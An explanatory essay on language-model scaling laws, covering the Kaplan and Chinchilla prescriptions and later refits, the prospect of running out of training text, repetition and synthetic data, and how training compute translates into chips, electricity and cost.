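# Can AI scaling continue when computing power, electricity, capital and labour grow at different rates?

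## What do scaling laws tell a developer to grow?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. Since 2020, developers of these models have used scaling laws to plan their largest training runs. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many small runs, that predict how much error will remain in a model of a given size after a given amount of training. A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once and must choose the size beforehand, so a wrong formula is expensive. Estimates of how many chips and how much electricity and money further progress would take also start from these formulas, although none of those quantities appears in them.

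Four quantities do appear. The number of parameters, N, is the size of the model: the count of the adjustable numbers that training sets. The number of tokens, D, is the length of the training text in word fragments. The loss, L, is the average prediction error. To compute it, one takes the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next and averages the negative natural logarithms, so a loss of 2 means that the right token received a probability of about 13.5% (as a geometric average), and a loss of 1.9 means about 15%. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and C is the number of them in a training run. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed.)

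Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a simple estimate of C. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, or 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token:

```
C ≈ 6 × N × D
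```

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. This estimate leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the text the model processes at once, but they are a small share of the total when large models process short passages. If training compute C is fixed, a developer who doubles the model's size must halve the training text. The lowest loss lies somewhere between a huge model trained on little text and a tiny model trained on a great deal, and scaling laws are used to find that point.

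### Two prescriptions

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor; here each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network, deep and narrow or shallow and wide, hardly mattered. For a given compute budget C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. By this result, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text, and stop training well before the model has learned all it can.

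They also noticed that their equations eventually contradict each other. At around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, the loss they predicted from compute fell below the lowest loss possible with a dataset growing that slowly. They thought the laws must break down at or before that point, which they could estimate only to within a factor of ten either way.

By then, much of the field had followed the advice. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and used 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, not far below the point of contradiction. It was trained on no more text than the smaller GPT-3.

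| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The last row comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) re-estimated the best split of compute between model size and data. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded which size reached the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, varied the model size within each, and found a clear minimum in the loss every time. Third, they fitted one formula to all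 the results. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, against Kaplan's 0.73. By these estimates, size and data should grow at about the same rate.

By this estimate, Gopher was roughly four times too large for its compute budget. To test the claim, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on all but four of 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench. Size and data may not explain the whole improvement, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokeniser, and its larger training text was more likely to contain leaked test passages. In a smaller but cleaner comparison in the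 same paper, at 10^21 FLOP, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, near the new optimum, beat a 4.74-billion-parameter model, the size given by Kaplan's law.

Why had two careful teams disagreed? Hoffmann's team blamed the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made at each step, which Kaplan's team had not lowered on a schedule suited to each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation and found it mostly wrong. They first reproduced the old result, obtaining exponents of 0.84 to 0.86 on two datasets. (Kaplan's own figure was 0.88 before a correction for batch size brought it to 0.73.) Then they removed the suspected faults one at a time:

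- Kaplan's count left out the operations of the model's last layer, which are about a tenth of the total in the larger models and most of it in the smallest. Counting them brought the exponent to 0.70.
- The learning rate had climbed to its full value over a fixed warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models on small budgets should have finished training before that. A shorter warm-up gave 0.60.
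- Matching the decline of the learning rate to the length of each run, as Hoffmann's team had proposed, moved the exponent only to 0.57.
- Tuning batch size, learning rate and one optimiser setting for each model size gave 0.50 to 0.52, even without any decline in the learning rate.

The corrections to warm-up and tuning lowered the loss of small models substantially and that of large models only slightly. This difference changes the slope of a line fitted to both, so a developer who extends the line over several orders of magnitude builds a model of the wrong size. Anyone who extrapolates from small runs faces the same risk, so I would not attribute the error just to one team's carelessness.

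### The loss formula and its optimum

The formula that Hoffmann's team fitted to all their runs has become the standard statement of the law:

```
L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β
```

E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra error due to the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra error due to finite training. The sum of these two fractions is the reducible loss, the part that more scale can remove.

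Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Original fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
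| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both Chinchilla itself and the other two estimates in the same paper. Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated that justifying the constants' narrow margins of error would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the cause was their fitting program, which averaged the errors instead of summing them and so stopped before reaching the best fit. Rounding β to 0.28 in the printed paper made the constants even less accurate. The refitted constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the rest of the evidence.

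The best split follows from the formula in a few lines. Since C ≈ 6ND, a choice of N settles D, and the loss becomes a function of N alone:

```
D = C/(6N)
L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β
```

At the lowest point of this curve its slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to N, setting the result to zero and multiplying by N gives

```
α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β
```

The left side measures how much the loss falls when the model grows by 1%, the right side how much it falls when the data grow by 1%. Either step costs 1% more compute, so if one bought more than the other, the developer could gain by shifting compute towards it. Solving for N and D gives

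```
N = G × (C/6)^a        a = β/(α + β)
D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b    b = α/(α + β)
G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))
```

With the refitted constants, a is 0.513, b is 0.487 and G is about 0.12. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the equations give 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind chose for Chinchilla.

If a developer has a hundred times the compute, the best model has 100^0.513, or about 10.6, times the parameters, and the best dataset has 100^0.487, or about 9.4, times the tokens. Under Kaplan's exponents, the developer would have needed 29 times the parameters and only 3.5 times the tokens. Much of the later worry about running out of text comes from this difference.

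Along the optimal path, the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α + β)), which is C^−0.178 with these constants, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49, times the compute. Starting from Gopher's budget, that means using 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model with about 530 billion parameters on 8.8 trillion tokens. Total loss would fall only from 1.97 to 1.90, because E does not change, and the average probability of the right token would rise from about 14% to 15%.

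The prescription to grow model size and data together in these proportions therefore applies only if a developer wants to reach a given loss with the fewest training operations. The proportions are also less certain at the scale where they matter most. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, the refit is compatible with any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### What later work has revised

The rule of equal growth has held up well for models that use all their parameters on every token. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differed from those implied by the architectures it described by up to 15.2%. Refitting the law with each of three possible counts left the optimum near 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately altered the counts. Multiplying every count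 by a constant changed the recommended ratio but kept it steady across compute budgets, whereas adding a constant to every count made the ratio drift as compute grew. This fits the diagnosis of Kaplan's error, because omitting a layer has much the same effect as adding or subtracting a constant. The study reanalysed the original data, however, and did not add larger models.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reaches a similar result from theory, deriving a value of one third for both exponents. Size and data then each grow as C^(1/2), and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). The paper reports good agreement with two sets of training runs. Halving the reducible loss would then take 64 times the compute, a little more than the 49 times above.

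The shape of the formula is more open to dispute. Its two fractions simply add up, which means that the benefit of more data does not depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 existing runs and 134 of their own and found that it does depend: growing both together helps more than the sum allows. They proposed raising the sum to a power k:

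```
L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E
```

On their own runs, the average error in predicting the largest held-out models fell from 5.17% to 0.70%. On the older set it fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%, although predictions along a single axis improved on both. The derivation above still holds, since whatever split minimises the sum also minimises a power of it. But the constants must be fitted again, and Videau and colleagues calculate that the two laws' recommended ratios end up 100-fold apart at the scale of frontier models. That number deserves caution because the largest model in their data had 25 billion parameters. Still, two formulas can describe the same runs well and recommend different choices for the next model, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) contains a similar warning. Its formula, which also includes batch size and the number of training steps, agrees with a Chinchilla-type fit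 about the best model size over only a small range of budgets, and the paper advises against using the new formula to choose model size.

A larger revision changes the meaning of N. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks (the experts) and send each token through only a few of them. The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameter count, meaning the number of parameters used for any one token, so this count replaces N in the 6ND rule. The total count still affects how much the model can store. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent and the University of Macau, calls the older laws inapplicable to these models and reports that the best share of parameters to keep active shrinks as the total grows.

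In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models seemed to fade at very large sizes, but noted that the evidence came from runs with a fixed amount of data. Newer fits are more favourable. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), using a smaller fraction of the model per token raised the best total parameter count, lowered the best active parameter count and reduced the attainable loss at all five budgets examined. The old advice to grow model size and data together still applies in an altered form, with *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) recommending that active capacity and data grow together. Developers of these models must also choose the total parameter count, and the main drawback of raising it is that the model needs more memory.

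### What the law does not contain

The formula depends on the number of operations and not on their price. If the price of electricity doubled, the best split for 10^25 FLOP would stay the same, though the developer might no longer be able to afford 10^25 FLOP. Hoffmann's team treated the budget as known in advance from the number of chips and the time available. L is the same whether the operations take a month on many chips or a year on few.

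The law also leaves out skilled work, although it depends on it. The fitted curves describe well-tuned models, and Porian's corrections show how much poor tuning can distort them. The optimum also ignores what happens after training. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers who expect many users often train a small model on far more data than the optimum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3 8B.

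Lower loss also doesn't guarantee that a model will be better at any particular task. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, and that whether lower loss meant better performance on real tasks still had to be tested. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher but did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. The link between loss and ability is weaker still in mixture-of-experts models. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that reasoning performance does not consistently rise or fall as a model uses a smaller share of its experts, and cites evidence that larger models help with knowledge questions while more data helps with programming tasks. A developer who cares most about code may therefore want a different balance of model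 size and data from the one that minimises average loss.

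## What does a model lose when data or size lags behind?

Developers cannot always follow the advice to grow a model and its training text together, because they may run out of text or lack the memory for a larger model. The loss formula can be used to measure the effect of either shortage in terms of compute. It gives the loss of a large run in which only one input has grown, and the amount of compute a balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss.

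### The price of lopsided growth

Take Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens as the starting point, and use the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted. The two fractions that make up the reducible loss are then

```
A/N^α = 482.01 / (7 × 10^10)^0.3478     = 0.0815
B/D^β = 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658  = 0.0752
reducible loss                          = 0.1567
```

Suppose the developer gets ten times the compute and spends all of it on parameters. The model grows to 700 billion parameters. The first fraction shrinks by a factor of 10^0.3478, or 2.23, and the second stays where it was:

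```
0.0815/2.23 + 0.0752 = 0.0366 + 0.0752 = 0.1118
```

In a balanced run with k times the compute, parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of k, which halves the exponents:

```
reducible loss = 0.0815/k^0.1739 + 0.0752/k^0.1829
```

This comes to 0.1118 when k is about 6.7. The lopsided run therefore performs only as well as a balanced run with 6.7 times the original compute, so a third of its tenfold compute is wasted. The same steps give the other values in the table.

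| Increase in compute | Balanced equivalent if only parameters grow | Balanced equivalent if only tokens grow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.7 times | 6.0 times |
| 100 times | 20 times | 16 times |
| 1,000 times | 36 times | 26 times |
| Unlimited | 62 times | 39 times |

Imbalance does little harm at first because, near the optimum, 1% more of either input lowers the loss by the same amount. The harm grows because the fraction for the neglected input never shrinks. After a thousandfold increase in size, the model has 70 trillion parameters and the size fraction is down to 0.0074, so adding more parameters can barely lower the loss. The data fraction remains 0.0752 however large the model gets, and more than 96% of the compute has been wasted.

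These figures depend heavily on the constants. With the rounded values that Hoffmann and colleagues first published, increasing parameters alone tenfold is worth only as much as a balanced increase of about 4 times, and increasing them a thousandfold is worth about 11 times. This is because, under those values, two thirds of Chinchilla's reducible loss comes from its limited data. The refit has better support but is also imprecise, and nobody has tested the thousandfold case by training a 70-trillion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens.

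### How much text there is

Text is more likely than model size to stop growing. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the stock of public human writing with the demand for it. In a 2024 revision, they estimated that the indexed web held 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They started from roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index, about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open datasets, contained about 130 trillion tokens. Adding closed platforms and private messages brought the total to about 3,100 trillion.

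Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates. They also allowed for training on the same text several times, which they thought could make a dataset worth up to five times its size. The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, while the stock of text was growing by 0% to 10% a year. In the median projection, training sets would match the stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032, at about 400 trillion effective tokens. Training a compute-optimal model on all of that would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, some 85,000 times the compute used for Chinchilla.

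*AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, gives a similar estimate. It was produced by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and where several of the paper's contributors worked. The report puts the stock of public human text between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens and the growth of training sets at 2.7-fold a year. On that trend, frontier runs could use up the stock before 2030. Outsiders cannot easily check how close developers are, because the makers of some of the largest models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, have not disclosed how much text they used.

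Images and video could add to the supply of training data, but estimates of how much differ widely because nobody knows how many tokens of text a picture is worth. Existing encoders turn one image into anything from a few dozen tokens to 1,024. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were 300 trillion tokens' worth of images and 1,350 trillion of video, and concluded that this would not prevent a shortage. *AI in 2030* suggests that such data might enlarge the stock tenfold or more. The extra data would help a language model only if learning from pictures carries over to language, and there is little research on that.

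Training on private messages and text from closed platforms would postpone the data shortage by about a year and a half, but it would seriously violate users' privacy. Paying people to write new text is also impractical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### Reading the same text again

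The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. Most large language models before 2023 were trained for a single epoch, meaning one full pass through the data, and some researchers advised against repetition. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested it in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), training more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters and repeating the data up to 1,500 times. In one comparison, they trained two models of 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens each. One trained only on fresh text, while the other went through the same 44 billion tokens four times and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher.

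To describe the declining value of repetition, they replaced D in the loss formula with an effective amount of data, D′. Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15:

```
D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))
```

Training on the same text four times is worth as much as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text, or 93% of the benefit of having four times as much. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much text, and the limit is 16 times, however often the text is repeated. In the worked example above, four passes over Chinchilla's text would lower the data floor from 0.075 to about 0.046, and endless repetition would lower it to 0.027.

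Repetition also changes the best split of compute between model size and passes over the data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that extra parameters lost their value faster than extra passes, so a developer short of text should increase the number of passes somewhat faster than the size of the model. They confirmed this in a test with 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP and 25 billion unique tokens, where a model with 27% fewer parameters reached a lower loss than one sized by the Chinchilla law. Adding computer code to the text could also double the effective amount of data, even for tests that involved only ordinary language.

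The formula's one known fault is that it does not allow for further repetition making a model worse. In some runs, such as those with 44 passes over the data, the loss began to rise partway through training because the models were overfitting, meaning they memorised their training text and became worse at predicting new text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, examined how far a better method could push back this limit. They fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text, placed no limit on compute and looked for the lowest loss they could reach. Three approaches gave different floors:

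- Repeating the text and enlarging the model, with the usual settings, reached a loss of 3.75. Beyond a certain point both steps made the model worse, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.
- Strengthening weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, made larger models better again. The best setting was up to 30 times the usual one. Extrapolating to unlimited size gave a floor of 3.43.
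- Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, known as ensembling, brought the extrapolated floor to 3.17 when both the number of models and their size grew without limit.

Kim and colleagues estimate that the first approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match the third. The first approach already included repetition, so this gain is additional to what repetition provides. Part of the 5.17 figure is extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large models, but an actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models achieved a factor of 3.75. They also trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on the output of an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage, so the final model doesn't have to be huge.

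Their largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times fewer than a frontier developer uses. The advantage held across the four dataset sizes they tried, and their fitted curves suggest that it would persist, though they describe that analysis as preliminary. Even if it does, better methods would only reduce the minimum amount of data a model needs, and a fivefold saving equals less than two years of growth in training sets at the recent rate.

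### Text written by models

Developers can also have models write new training text, known as synthetic data. This works best where a computer can check the result. A model writes many solutions to a programming or mathematics problem, and the developer discards those that fail the tests and trains the next model on the rest. A small amount of human material can yield far more training text this way. Epoch AI cites an estimate that tens of millions of tokens of human-generated problems led to trillions of generated tokens for training DeepSeek R1, a Chinese company's model that was trained to reason step by step.

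The evidence is weaker for ordinary prose, where there is no test to pass. Villalobos and colleagues describe studies in which models trained repeatedly on other models' output produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic text, a failure called model collapse. Other studies found diminishing or even negative returns. Mixing human and synthetic text reduces the danger. For example, Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The second model clearly beat the first and matched the 3.43 floor for a single model of unlimited size.

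The first model knew nothing about the world beyond those 200 million tokens, so its synthetic text added no new facts but got more out of the existing data. Kim and colleagues point to a theory in which the new model in effect combines its own random starting point with what the first model learned, much like a small ensemble. Programs that pass their tests are different because each test adds information that the model did not have.

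Generating the text also takes compute. A 2024 analysis by Epoch AI estimated the cost of training a new model with ten times the compute of the model that generates its data. If the generating model has N parameters, a compute-optimal new model has about 3.2N. Having the generating model reason step by step improves its output about as much as ten times the training compute would, but each token then takes ten times as much compute to generate.

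```
writing one token:      10 × 2N     = 20N operations
training on one token:  6 × 3.2N    ≈ 19N operations
```

Synthetic data thus roughly doubles the compute a run needs. If compute grows twentyfold and all of it goes into parameters, the gain is about the same as from tenfold balanced growth in parameters and data. Spending half the compute on generating data also leaves enough for tenfold balanced growth, so the two options are about equal at that point. A developer does better to accept the data shortage if compute grows less than twentyfold, and to use synthetic text if it grows more, provided that the synthetic text is as good as human text.

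That is a large proviso. Epoch AI called its estimate very speculative and noted that nobody had yet shown the technique to work at scale in the main training of a frontier model. A year later, it reported a widespread belief that the newest frontier models relied heavily on synthetic data. But a model's unaided output still reflects only the patterns it has already learned, and if the checking is imperfect, generating more candidates eventually stops improving the quality of those that pass.

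### Small models with long training

Developers who train a small model for longer than the optimum do so to save compute in later use, where each token costs about 2N operations. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the calculation. Instead of seeking the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, they fixed the loss and minimised the total:

```
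total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens served)
```

In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead saves 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 17% of the total compute for training and serving.

The refitted constants allow the same calculation for Chinchilla, assuming it will serve 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime. Halving the model to 35 billion parameters raises the first fraction of the loss, which depends on model size, from 0.0815 to 0.1037. To keep the total at 0.1567, the second fraction, which depends on training data, must fall from 0.0752 to 0.0530, which takes 2.6 times as much training text. The other sizes in the table are calculated the same way, so every model in it has the same predicted loss.

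| Parameters | Training tokens | Training (10^23 FLOP) | Serving (10^23 FLOP) | Total (10^23 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 14.0 | 19.9 |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 6.2 | 10.0 | 16.2 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 | 7.0 | 14.7 |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 11.7 | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 19.5 | 4.0 | 23.5 |

The 35-billion-parameter model takes 30% more compute to train than Chinchilla but uses 26% less over its lifetime. Its total compute falls below Chinchilla's after about 2.5 trillion served tokens. The developer has to guess the demand before training starts, and if only 1 trillion tokens are needed, the smaller model uses about 15% more compute in total. Shrinking the model further soon stops saving compute, because the size fraction then limits how low the loss can go. According to the formula, no amount of text would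 bring a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters to this loss.

Sardana and colleagues tested such long training with 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using each text only once. Loss kept falling as training was extended to 10,000 tokens per parameter in the smallest model and to as many as 1,000 in larger ones. But it fell more slowly than predicted by a formula fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, so the last two rows of the table, with more than 300 tokens per parameter, are probably too optimistic. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) also reports that a scaling law for long training must be fitted to data that includes such runs.

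Training a model on more tokens than is optimal for its size saves compute when serving users, but it also makes the shortage of text worse. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if frontier developers used five times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters from 2025 on, they would exhaust the stock of public text a year earlier, with a training run of only 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

### How much imbalance a developer can afford

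A single training run can depart slightly from the rule of growing everything together without needing much more compute. Under the refitted formula, a model trained with twice the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters needs only about 5% more training compute to reach the same loss as a balanced one. At ten times the optimal ratio it needs about 65% more, and at a hundred times it needs nearly six times the compute of a balanced run. Villalobos and colleagues put Meta's Llama 3 70B at about ten times the optimal ratio, and note that developers generally accept larger imbalances only for smaller models such as Llama 3 8B, where the extra training compute is manageable.

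The optimal ratio of data to model size depends on the method. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that produce text by gradually refining a whole passage instead of writing one token after another. For a given amount of compute, the optimal amount of data for these models is 2.2 to 6.7 times what the Chinchilla law prescribes, and the optimal model size is correspondingly smaller.

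The rule becomes binding when one input stops growing while compute keeps multiplying, but even then its effect is gradual. If human text ran out at 400 trillion effective tokens, the formula implies that the next tenfold increase in compute, spent on parameters alone, would still be worth about as much as a sevenfold increase under balanced growth. (This is little more than a guess, because the run would be at least ten million times larger than those used to fit the formula.) Most remedies, including larger models, ensembles and synthetic text, use more compute to make up for missing data. A shortage of text is therefore more likely to raise demand for chips and electricity than to stop training runs from growing, as long as developers can still get the compute.

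## How fast must the inputs grow, and how fast do they grow?

Developers carry out the operations in a training run on chips that they buy or rent and use for a period of time. The chips need electricity, cooling and a building. To judge whether training runs can keep growing, we therefore need to estimate how much of each input the operations require and how quickly its supply is growing.

### From operations to chips, power and money

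The number of chips a run needs depends on the number of operations, the speed of each chip, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

```
chips = operations / (speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds)
```

Take a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is ten times the largest run on public record, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. According to the refitted loss formula, the best use of that many operations would be a model with about 7.5 trillion parameters trained on 110 trillion tokens. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at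 40% utilisation, then

```
chips = 5 × 10^27 / (10^15 × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.45 million
```

The run needs about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Training with less precise 8-bit numbers doubles the speed of each chip, which halves the number needed to about 720,000. Epoch AI expected the largest single site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. At that size, Colossus 2 could finish the run in about 130 days with 16-bit numbers or 66 days with 8-bit numbers, if it did nothing else.

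How much power this takes depends on the chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI counted 1,700 watts per chip in 2024 to cover the other server parts, networking and cooling. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so they need less power per H100-equivalent. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,100 watts each. The New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 GW of capacity, or about 1,600 watts each, and a capital cost of $35 billion.

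| Type of hardware | Power per H100-equivalent | Power for the run | Cost of buying the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips at 2024 prices | 1.7 kW | 2.5 GW | $43 billion (chips only) |
| New Carlisle | 1.6 kW | 2.3 GW | $72 billion |
| OpenAI's mix of chips, end of 2025 | 1.1 kW | 1.6 GW | about $60 billion |

The cost in the last row assumes up-front spending of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, a figure from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If OpenAI's 1.9 GW also includes cooling, the true cost is somewhat lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of a site's total power. These figures would put the cost between $47 billion and $70 billion.

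A developer doesn't have to pay all of this for one run, because the hardware lasts for years. In a cost model of a typical one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI spreads the purchase price over the equipment's working life and adds running costs, which gives a total of $8.5 billion a year. At that rate, using 1.6 GW for 100 days costs about $3.7 billion, before any profit for the owner. If the servers lasted only three years, the run would cost about $5.7 billion. At the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs roughly $0.6 billion per gigawatt-year, or 7% of the total. A developer could therefore pay twice as much for electricity and add only about 7% to the cost of training, but would still have to get enough of it in one place on time.

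### The measured rates

If the length of the run, the precision and the utilisation stay the same, a fivefold larger run needs five times as much computing power. The table shows how fast computing power and the inputs behind it have been growing. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, including two of its running collections of findings, *AI scaling* and *AI data centers*. The rates for capital expenditure and chip prices come from Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026). Hyperscalers are the largest owners of data centres, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. All rates are yearly factors, so 1.7× means growth of 70% a year.

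| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs | about 5× (4–6×) | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 2023 to late 2026 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | to late 2026 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Computing power of the largest site | 3.3× (doubling every 7 months) | since August 2024 | Epoch AI, June 2026 |
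| Capacity of new AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5× (about 6× in 2023) | since 2024 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Electrical power of the largest site | 2.3× (doubling every 10 months) | since mid-2024 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure | about 1.7× | 2025, with similar plans for 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Computing power per dollar of chips | about 1.3× | historical trend | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
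| Power capacity of all US data centres | 1.15× (1.1–1.3×) | forecast to 2030 | Epoch AI, 2024 |
| Staff at Anthropic | about 3× | recent years | head-counts in press reports |
| Staff at OpenAI | about 1.7× | recent years | head-counts in press reports |

Some of these rates are less certain than others. Developers have published little about their largest runs since early 2025, so the fivefold trend may not hold in 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers a longer period and gives growth of 4.1× a year since 2010 for the most notable AI models of all kinds. The staff figures are also rough, because market-research firms have counted about twice as many people at OpenAI as the press has.

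Growth in the largest sites may also be slowing. Epoch AI's list of planned sites runs to January 2028, when Meta's Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Growth from 1.1 million to 3.7 million in 18 months is about 2.2× a year. If the trend since 2024 continued, the largest site would have 6.5 million by January 2028. Developers may still announce or speed up other sites before then.

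### How unequal rates fit together

None of the inputs in the table has grown fivefold a year, yet the computing power used in the largest training runs has. This is possible partly because several of the rates multiply. If spending rises by 70% and each dollar buys 30% more computing power, purchases of computing power grow 2.2-fold (1.7 × 1.3). That is close to the measured 2.5-fold growth in new chip capacity. The match need not be exact, because hyperscalers do not spend everything on chips. They planned to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, partly on leases for future data centres, power contracts and maintenance, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

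Electrical capacity has also grown more slowly than computing power. The largest site's electrical capacity grew 2.3-fold a year and its computing power 3.3-fold, so computing power per watt rose by about 40% a year. In both 2024 and 2025, OpenAI tripled its electrical capacity and roughly quadrupled its computing power.

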